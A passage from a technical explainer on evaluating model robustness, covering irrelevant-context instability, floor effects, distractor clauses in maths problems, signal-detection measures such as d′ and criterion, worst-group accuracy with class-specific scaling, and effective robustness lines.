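This makes it hard to follow a fixed list of fragile questions through retraining. In a smaller experiment on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, the changes in the base version of Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of only 0.01 with those in the further-trained version. The further training raised accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5% but also raised worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

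The effect also depends on the type and length of the context. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to cause measurable instability, and longer contexts generally caused more. The affected questions changed with length too. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. When web pages, random real tokens or unrelated questions and answers replaced the made-up words, the correlations between types of context averaged 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. A result for one type of context at one length is therefore weak evidence about other types or lengths.

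Reasoning before answering helped considerably. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a little reasoning, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Many people use these models with reasoning switched on, so the figures in the table probably overstate the problem in ordinary use.

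### Changing a document's form but not its content

Made-up words are easy to recognise as useless, but in many applications a model has to find the answer in documents from a search engine, so it can't ignore the context altogether. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, tested whether the form of such documents affects the answer. They simplified the language or made it more academic, had a language model paraphrase the text, reordered the sentences, converted the text to formats such as JSON and HTML, or added a date or a web address.

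Two checks were meant to keep the content fixed. A language model had to judge that the original and the new version implied each other, and the correct answer had to appear in the same words as before.

Yang and colleagues then compared results before and after each alteration. The win rate is the share of cases that went from wrong to right, the lose rate is the share that went from right to wrong, and the robustness rate is the share where correctness stayed the same. The win rate minus the lose rate gives the net change, and their sum measures instability. When a document contained the answer to a question that Mistral-7B could also answer from memory, simplifying the document's language gave a win rate of 7.67% and a lose rate of 7.33%. Accuracy rose only from 73.02% to 73.37%, although 15% of the results had changed. Converting the documents to JSON caused more losses than wins, with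 a win rate of 3.51% and a lose rate of 7.96%.

One weakness of these rates is that they count a switch from one wrong answer to another as robust. Each rate also compares one response with only one other and doesn't subtract a noise floor, so any randomness in the model's answers would add to both wins and losses.

The same study shows how the choice of test cases can inflate a gain. Yang and colleagues built a smaller test set from cases in which both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had been unstable. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the right answer for both versions of a document. On the smaller set, its robustness rate for changes of style rose from 10.0% to 96.5%. On questions from another dataset, with documents from Bing, the same training raised it only from 87.5% to 88.5%. A second training method reached 96.5% on the smaller set and 94.5% on the other questions. The starting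 score on the smaller set was low largely because the researchers had picked cases where the model failed, so the 86.5-point rise is a poor guide to how much the training would help elsewhere.

### When a model has little accuracy to lose

*The Illusion of Robustness* warns that a floor effect can look like robustness, because context can't lower a model's score on questions it already fails every time. For example, GPT-4.1 appears very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, with an instability of 1.0 point and a worst-tail degradation of 5.4, but it answers only 3.8% of the questions correctly without any context.

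The problem is clearer when each loss is compared with the model's original accuracy. GPT-4.1's loss of 5.4 points on a tenth of the questions is 0.54 points over the whole test, or about a seventh of its 3.8% accuracy. Mistral-Large-3's loss of 53.2 points on a tenth of GPQA is 5.3 points over the whole test, or about a tenth of its 50.7% accuracy. By this standard, GPT-4.1 lost more, even though its worst-tail degradation was much smaller.

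The retrieval study also has strong floor effects. When the documents didn't contain the answer and Mistral-7B didn't know it either, the robustness rate was above 98% for every alteration. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model being wrong both with and without the alteration, and they base their main comparisons on documents that do contain the answer.

A floor effect can also make real progress look bad. A model that learns to answer more questions has more correct answers to lose, so its instability may rise even if it is no more sensitive than before. This may explain part of the increase in Gemma's worst-tail degradation, but it doesn't explain all differences between models. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 had higher accuracy than Grok 4.20 (50.0% vs. 19.5%) but lower instability (2.4 points vs. 4.7).

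### Whether the added text is irrelevant

All these measures assume that the added context leaves the right answer unchanged. This is obvious when the context is made-up words, but it may not be when the context is a sentence that fits the question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and added clauses that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

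The irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as evidence that models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

That conclusion depends on the clauses being irrelevant, which is debatable for some of them. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, and o1-preview and o1-mini got it wrong by subtracting the donated items. But the donation is worded as a condition, and a person might well assume that it affects the answer.

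A re-test in March 2026 was designed to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of distraction. Because the original problems with added clauses were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. The rejected clauses included a remark that three of a basketball player's shots were later found to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

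The re-test is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the original drop, but it leaves room for a small real effect. With 117 problems and an accuracy of around 95%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of nearly 3 points, which rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of 4 or 5. The filter is also uncertain. A second model kept 36% of the same clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. A model may also reject clauses that are irrelevant but tempting, which are the ones the test needs. Asking people to solve the altered problems would be a better check. If they also subtract the small kiwis, the problem is unclear, and if they don't, the model has made a mistake.

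Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, involved people in rebuilding the set. They also wrote neutral filler clauses with the same length and numbers as the distracting ones, and describe them as less distracting. Extra length and extra digits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. In Llama 3.3 70B, they traced the errors to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. Strengthening the influence of certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, corrected 51% of the failures. The model could evidently reach the intended answer in many of the cases it got wrong, but this doesn't show whether its first reading was unreasonable.

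Making the added text more clearly irrelevant can also make the prompt read strangely. For example, GSM-IC, an earlier test set, adds a remark about the size of a brother's shoes to a problem about money in the bank. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the links between clauses help models solve maths problems, excludes GSM-IC because such remarks make the text awkward or even incoherent. A model's errors on GSM-IC might come from this strangeness and tell us little about ordinary prompts.

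Even so, ambiguity can't be the only reason models react to irrelevant text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of context and illustrates them with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". The last column gives the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) for "Berlin".

| Kind of context | Text placed before the sentence | Change in the logit |
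|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| States a wrong answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

If the scores for all other words stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth. A remark about computers has no bearing on the capital of Germany, yet in this example it lowered the score nearly as much as a false statement about the capital did. The table also shows why "irrelevant" is too broad a label for a test set. The sentence about France doesn't contain the answer either, but it raised the score, probably because it shows what kind of answer belongs there. If a test mixes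 such sentences with remarks about computers, their effects could cancel and leave a net change near zero.

### A model that always gives the same answer

Suppose a model calls every film review positive. Irrelevant text can't change its answer, so its net change, instability and worst-tail degradation are all zero and its robustness rate is 100%. It also satisfies the definition of counterfactual invariance for every feature. None of these measures tests whether a model responds to relevant text.

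Training for stability can produce a model that ignores its input. Veitch and colleagues applied their penalty to MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words often appear in pairs labeled as contradictions. A moderate penalty improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples with little loss of overall accuracy. When they made the penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, and its accuracy on the worst group was zero.

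A less extreme version of the problem is a model that ignores context whether or not it is useful. Kukreja and colleagues ran into this when they tried to undo the effect of irrelevant text inside five small models. They replaced the output of the attention heads in the middle layers with what those heads had produced without any context. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost score for the right answer, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer. A test with only irrelevant context would have shown just the improvement. A narrower change, which stopped about ten attention heads from reading the added text, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and kept most of the benefit of helpful context.

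Evaluations should therefore measure stability alongside consistency on label-changing pairs, in which an edit reverses a review's meaning. If the team's retrained model has become steadier because its predictions depend less on the text, it will also miss these edits, and its consistency on the pairs will fall. The model that calls every review positive has a consistency of zero on these pairs.

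## Separating better discrimination from a changed mix of right answers

A model that calls every film review positive scores 80% on a test set in which 80% of the reviews are positive, and 20% on a set in which 20% are. Its accuracy depends entirely on the mix of right answers. Better models depend on the mix too, though less, so a model can score higher on a counterfactual set without getting better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

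Two rates make this visible. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. If π is the share of reviews in the set that are positive, then

accuracy = π × hit rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose retraining raises a model's hit rate from 0.50 to 0.80 and its false-positive rate from 0.25 to 0.567, on both the original and the counterfactual set. The last three rows of the table show measures explained below.

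| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the counterfactual set (80% positive) | 55% | 73% |
| Accuracy on the original set (20% positive) | 70% | 51% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.34 | −0.51 |

The model has only lowered its decision threshold. With these rates, it would gain on any set in which more than about 51% of the reviews are positive and lose on any set with fewer. A team that looked only at the counterfactual set would report a gain of 18 points.

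The mix also creates a gap between the two sets before any retraining. At the same threshold, the model scored 70% on one set and 55% on the other because of label shift alone. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, use the term only when the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. A model's hit rate and false-positive rate are then the same on both sets. Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the probability of each label for a given text does not.

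Real data often fit neither definition, because labels and features change together. Editing reviews, for example, changes both the wording within each label and the number of reviews with that label. A tester should therefore measure both rates separately on each set.

### Measures that set the mix aside

Balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight, however many examples it has:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [hit rate + (1 − false-positive rate)]

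It needs no assumptions about the model, but it depends on the threshold. In the example it barely changed because the threshold moved from one side of its best position to the other. With the same ability to tell the labels apart, the model could reach 63% at the best threshold or fall almost to 50% at an extreme one.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It requires a graded score for each example, such as the probability the model gives to "positive", but no assumption about how those scores are distributed, as Cacioli (2026) points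 out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*.

When only the final answers are available, signal detection theory offers a substitute. The theory comes from research on human perception. It assumes that the evidence for "positive" follows a normal distribution among the positive reviews and another among the negative ones, that the two have the same spread, and that the model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the model:

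d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. It is above zero if the model tends not to answer "positive". In the example, d′ is 0.67 both before retraining (0 + 0.67) and after it (0.84 − 0.17). If the assumptions hold, d′ also equals √2 × z(AUC), so the AUC is 0.68 both times.

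None of these measures depends on how many examples have each label. An uneven mix only makes the estimates less precise, as Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*.

They can also split a gain into parts. In the earlier example of a moved threshold, accuracy rose from 55% to 70% on the negative reviews, which made up four fifths of the set, and fell from 80% to 70% on the rest. The model's d′ rose from 0.97 to 1.05, so it became slightly better at telling negative reviews from the rest. But if d′ had stayed at 0.97 while accuracy on negative reviews reached 70%, overall accuracy would still have risen from 60% to 69.4%, so the moved threshold accounts for more than nine points of the ten-point gain.

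### Moving a language model's threshold

Several papers from 2026 apply signal detection theory to language models. One of them, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on When2Call, a test of how well a model decides when to call an external tool. The models have almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini), but Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

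Dong and colleagues then moved the threshold on purpose. They wrote yes-or-no questions about whether a tool would improve a situation, such as a humidifier in a dry or wet room. Adding a suitable vector to a model's internal activations made it more likely to answer yes. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had this vector added. In all four, the threshold shifted towards acting. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, although the data for two of them were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change.

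The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. The AUC changed by less than 0.02 on the five where Dong and colleagues could compute it. Balanced accuracy still rose by up to six points where a model had started out too cautious, but it stayed level or fell, in one case by about ten points, where a model had started out too eager. A gain of several points in balanced accuracy can therefore come from a change in the threshold alone.

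Training the same four models on the right answers, by contrast, raised their d′ and improved their accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points. But on the other benchmarks, d′ rose in some cases and fell in others, and the changes were no larger than after training on shuffled answers. So a higher d′ is good evidence that a gain isn't just a change of threshold, but the model may only have become familiar with one style of question.

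A model's apparent threshold can also be a bias toward one answer word. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake, they found that the caution of four of the 16 models was mostly a bias toward answering "No". With film reviews, a tester can check for this by asking half the time whether the review is negative.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied only how thoroughly the recommender claimed, in the accompanying text, to have checked its choice. Without any such claim, the models rejected 99% of the flawed recommendations and 39% of the sound ones. With the most elaborate claims, they rejected 100% and 60%. Accuracy, which equals balanced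 accuracy here because half the recommendations were sound, fell from 80% to 70%. c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68.

The d′ figures are less informative than they look, because the models caught nearly every error. A hit rate of exactly 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the hits and one case to the total. With about 285 flawed recommendations at each level of detail, this correction gives a perfect record a z of 2.92. Twice as many cases would have given a z of 3.13, raising d′ by about 0.2 without any change in the models. The experiment shows clearly that the models rejected more sound work, but it could hardly have detected an improvement in sensitivity.

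Laubrock varied the mix of right answers stated in the prompt, which said that either 20% or 80% of a set of German texts were by an AI. Six language models, each tested before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, judged whether the texts were by a human or an AI. Stating 80% instead of 20% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt stated. Sensitivity (d′) stayed only roughly fixed, changing by 0.14 on average in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion moved reliably in every one and d′ in three.

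After assistant training, five of the six models overreacted to the stated share. Raising it from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI", but in those five models it added between 3.67 and 10.93. A prompt that hints at the mix of labels can therefore shift a model's threshold a lot, so the two sets in a robustness test should use identical prompts.

Laubrock also found differences that a change in threshold can't explain. On newspaper texts, the assistant version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, meaning it tended to judge human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the texts, so the model must have treated some evidence of AI writing as evidence of human writing, or the reverse.

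### When the evidence is more spread out for one label

Cacioli tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes the criterion without changing sensitivity. Three models gave 168,000 answers to factual questions across seven temperatures. The AUC measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature moved the criterion as predicted, but it also raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the model judged different material at each setting. The result therefore provides little evidence about thresholds in ordinary classification, where the texts stay fixed.

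The study's other finding matters more for d′, which assumes that the distributions of evidence for right and wrong answers have equal variance. If they do, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-positive rate) at different thresholds is a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, between 0.54 and 0.84 at a temperature of 1, so the evidence was more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones.

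A corrected measure takes the slope, s, into account. In the form that *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives, it is

dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-positive rate)]

(Cacioli prints the formula with s on the hit rate instead, which is right only if s stands for the inverse ratio.) The correction can reverse a conclusion. If the slope in the worked example were 0.6, dₐ would rise from 0.49 to 0.90 while d′ stayed at 0.67, so d′ would hide a real improvement. With the same slope, changing only the threshold could halve d′. A team can't determine the slope from one hit rate and one false-positive rate, so a team with access to the model's scores should report the AUC or dₐ rather than d′.

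Cacioli's models produced free-form answers rather than choosing between two labels, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in classifying reviews. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* warns against applying the theory too readily to free-form answers. A popular ratio meant to measure how efficiently confidence tracks correctness requires a yes-or-no decision separate from the confidence rating, which free-form answers don't contain. When the researchers computed the ratio anyway, it ranked the models almost exactly as their slopes did, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

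### HANS and the losses on its other half

Researchers ran into the threshold problem earlier with HANS, the challenge set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to test for three shortcuts in judging whether one sentence entails another. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives an example of a pair that defeats each shortcut.

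| Shortcut: a sentence entails… | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In half of the HANS pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. Models trained on the standard MNLI data did very poorly on HANS because they almost always predicted entailment, as *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports. They got nearly all of the entailment half right and hardly any of the other half. A model that switched to answering "not entailed" every time would gain almost 100 points on the non-entailment half and lose as many on the entailment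 half.

The same 2019 paper measured this trade by scoring each label separately. RM, one of the methods it compares, did better on non-entailment "at the cost of significant degradation" on entailment. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) guards against a related problem in its own method, which trains a small model on overlap features alone and uses it to steer the main model away from them. The small model could learn which label is more common instead of learning the shortcut, so the researchers gave entailment and non-entailment examples equal total weight when training it.

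Overall accuracy on HANS is a balanced accuracy, because the halves are the same size, but it can still rise when only the model's threshold for answering "entailment" changes. Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0% with their best method. A hypothetical model that answers "entailment" for 99% of the pairs where that is right and 94.2% of the pairs where it is wrong would also score 52.4%, with a d′ of 0.75. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to 64.7% on both halves without changing d′, so the overall score alone can't distinguish a threshold shift from better discrimination.

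On HANS, even d′ can't distinguish a model that relies less on word overlap from one that has raised its threshold for predicting entailment. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so a model that treats overlap as evidence for entailment raises every pair's entailment score by the same amount. If it stops relying on overlap, every score falls by that amount, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. The two explanations differ on pairs with little overlap. A model that has only raised its threshold will predict entailment less often there too, while a model that relies less on overlap should get more of the low-overlap entailment pairs right.

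*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) made this comparison and found that methods for reducing the bias helped on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, most of all those with full overlap. The methods had no effect or did harm on entailment pairs and on pairs towards the low end of the overlap range. A general fall in reliance on overlap would not easily explain this pattern, which suggests that the gains on HANS came at least partly from a greater tendency to answer "not entailed".

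However, a model can lose accuracy on the other half without its threshold having moved. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) planted an artificial cue in training data and varied the share of examples in which it pointed to the right label. When that share fell from 90% to 60%, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 78.5% on test examples where the cue was misleading and fell from 97.1% to 90.9% where it was helpful. These models relied less on the cue, so they lost the accuracy it had added where it was helpful. Accuracy on the original test set barely changed (83.6% and 84.1%).

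The scoring rule also matters. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so testers must merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed". The same paper compares the probability of entailment with the larger of the other two. If a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, this rule yields "entailment", but adding the last two together would yield "not entailed". Studies with different rules are in effect using different thresholds.

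### Worst-group accuracy and class-specific scaling

Many studies of spurious features divide the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and feature, and report the accuracy of the group with the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of the groups' accuracies

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. Combining the two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention gives 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, and hence on the mix of labels, but moving the threshold for calling a comment toxic can still change it.

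In one comparison on CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same debiasing method twice, once with features their system had found and once with single words statistically tied to a label. With the system's features, the model was more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones than it was with the single words. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the single words. They conclude that the model had suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. But a higher threshold for calling any comment toxic would produce the same pattern.

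Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measure how much a threshold alone can achieve. They take an ordinarily trained model and multiply its score for each label by a fixed factor before choosing the label with the highest result:

prediction = the label c with the largest sₓ × score(c), where sₓ is the factor for that label

With two labels, rescaling only moves the threshold. If the factor is 3 for "toxic" and 1 for "not toxic", the model calls a comment toxic when it gives that label a probability above 25%, instead of 50%. Each choice of factors gives an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy, and the best trade-offs across many choices form a curve. If a new training method lands on the ordinary model's curve, rescaling the ordinary model could have achieved the same result. The method has improved the model only if its whole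 curve lies above the ordinary model's.

Seo and Han summarise the curve as a single number, robust coverage. For each level of average accuracy, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that the model can reach without falling below that level, then average the results over all levels. Of their four datasets, only CivilComments is text. The others are images: CelebA (faces), Waterbirds (birds against different backgrounds) and FMoW (satellite pictures). The table gives results for CivilComments and CelebA. Group reweighting and Group DRO use group labels to give weak groups more influence in training, and JTT gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

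| Data | Training method | Worst-group accuracy | The same after rescaling | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (text) | Ordinary | 54.5% | 65.5% | 57.2 |
| CivilComments (text) | Group reweighting | 64.7% | 66.0% | 59.0 |
| CivilComments (text) | Group DRO | 67.7% | 68.8% | 60.6 |
| CelebA (images) | Ordinary | 34.5% | 82.8% | 83.0 |
| CelebA (images) | JTT | 75.1% | 82.9% | 77.3 |
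| CelebA (images) | Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 87.3 |

On the text data, Group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 13.2 points to 3.3 once both models are rescaled, and group reweighting's lead shrinks from 10.2 points to 0.5. The remaining differences are uncertain, since the ordinary model's robust coverage had a standard deviation of 5.1 over three runs. On CelebA, JTT more than doubles the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy, but its curve is lower overall. Group DRO's curve is higher than the ordinary model's, so its gain is more than a change of threshold. Seo and Han also found that giving rare labels more weight during training produced a CelebA model whose results fall at a point on the ordinary model's curve.

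The rescaled figures are somewhat flattering. Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure, so the ordinary text model's best worst-group accuracy and best average accuracy came from different factors. They also needed group labels on a separate set of examples to do this. When they used only 1% of those examples, the CelebA result fell from 82.8% to 79.2%, and its standard deviation rose from 3.3 points to 10.3.

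The same control would help with other reported gains. Ravuru and Srivastava's best method for CivilComments, which retrains only the last layer of BERT on balanced groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Shifting the ordinary BERT model's decision threshold until its average accuracy is also 91.0% would show how much of the 12.8-point rise a threshold change alone could have produced.

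That control should use one set of factors for the whole test set. Seo and Han also tried clustering examples by the model's internal features and choosing factors for each cluster, which raised the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.6% to 89.3%. These clusters can correspond to the spurious feature, such as the background behind a bird. Separate factors then partly correct for that feature, so the result no longer measures what a single threshold can do.

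## Choosing what to compare a drop in accuracy with

Accuracy usually falls when a model moves from its standard test set to a shifted one, such as a counterfactual set or a set of questions from a new source. Judging the fall only against the model's own standard score can mislead. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one image classifier that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, even though it is more accurate on both sets. Researchers have proposed comparing the shifted score with the scores of other models that have the same standard accuracy, with the score of a model trained on the new distribution, or with the same model's score on inputs that both distributions share.

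### Models of equal standard accuracy

Taori and colleagues collected 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and tested them in 213 conditions. For 78 ordinary models, trained without any method for improving robustness, they plotted accuracy on a shifted set against accuracy on the standard set. On ImageNetV2, a later set built by repeating the original collection procedure, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Standard accuracy therefore predicts how well an ordinary model should do on the shifted set, and effective robustness is the distance from that prediction:

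effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a model with standard accuracy x. The line is straight only on a transformed scale. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

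and find the slope w and the intercept b by linear regression over the ordinary models. The transformation allows for the fact that gains get harder near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for nearly as much as a rise from 80% to 90%, since both halve the errors.

If the fit for a counterfactual set gives w = 1 and b = −1.79, an ordinary model's odds of answering correctly on that set are one sixth of its odds on the original set.

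| Accuracy on the original set | Odds of a right answer | Expected accuracy on the counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 60% |
| 93% | 13.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 76% |

Before retraining, the team's model scored 90% on the original set and 60% on the shifted set. The line predicted 60%, so the model's effective robustness was zero. After retraining, it scored 90% and 70%, so its effective robustness was 10 points. If its accuracy on the original set had also risen to 93%, the line would have predicted 69%, and only about one of the ten points would count as robustness.

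The team also has to measure standard accuracy precisely. In this example, when accuracy on the original set is around 90%, each extra point adds about 2.7 points to the expected score. With 488 original reviews, a score of 90% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which makes the expected score uncertain by nearly 4 points.

A method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both test sets, so high effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted set when the method is applied. On one test that uses the hardest of several similar video frames, models trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the method had made them worse at the task. Most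 other methods did little on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which added one or two points for some of the most accurate models and nothing for others.

### Question answering in 2022

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to text. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions. The standard set was SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, news reports, school textbooks and medical articles. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

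The line is based on models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD. Effective robustness varied little with architecture or size, and two training methods designed to improve it, RXF and FreeLB, made little difference. Models that answered without any fine-tuning, or after seeing only a few worked examples in the prompt, were well above the line. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

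These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT. They also show that a model can have higher effective robustness without being more accurate on new questions. The best fully trained model and the best prompted model did about equally well on the 15 other sets, but the fully trained model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The prompted model had higher effective robustness only because its SQuAD score was lower, which was no reason to choose it for the new questions.

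### Which models set the line

A model's effective robustness depends on which models the line is fitted to. If Awadalla and colleagues had fitted it to the prompted models, those models would have had an effective robustness of about zero, and the fully trained ones would have had negative effective robustness.

The choice of standard set matters just as much. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set for both. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a standard set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the shifted set, which the model can exceed more easily. This may explain part of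 the prompted models' advantage in the question-answering study, since those models had little or no training on SQuAD.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard sets, one for each kind of training data:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets. They tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on a smaller collection called CIFAR-10, or on both. On one shifted set, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models dropped from 3.9 points to 0.6. The apparent robustness of CLIP and similar models, which learn from images with captions, also shrank.

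This solution requires a test set for each training distribution, and the makers of large language models rarely disclose what they trained on. If a model saw the original questions in training, its standard score is too high, so the line predicts too high a score on the shifted set and the model's effective robustness comes out too low. If it trained on text that resembles the shifted set, its effective robustness comes out too high. A team retraining its own model can avoid much of this problem by drawing its own line. Shi and colleagues trained models on different fractions of the data to get a range of accuracies. A team could do the same from a single base model, without the method it wants to test, so that all the models share the same unknown earlier training.

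A straight line may also fit badly. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Less accurate models scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among the better ones. A counterfactual set could bend in the same way if its creators kept only the edited examples that some model got wrong. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), a spurious correlation can bend the relation into a moon shape. It can even reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to read digits whose colours were spuriously linked to the labels. When many training labels were wrong, models with higher standard accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The slope stayed positive if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

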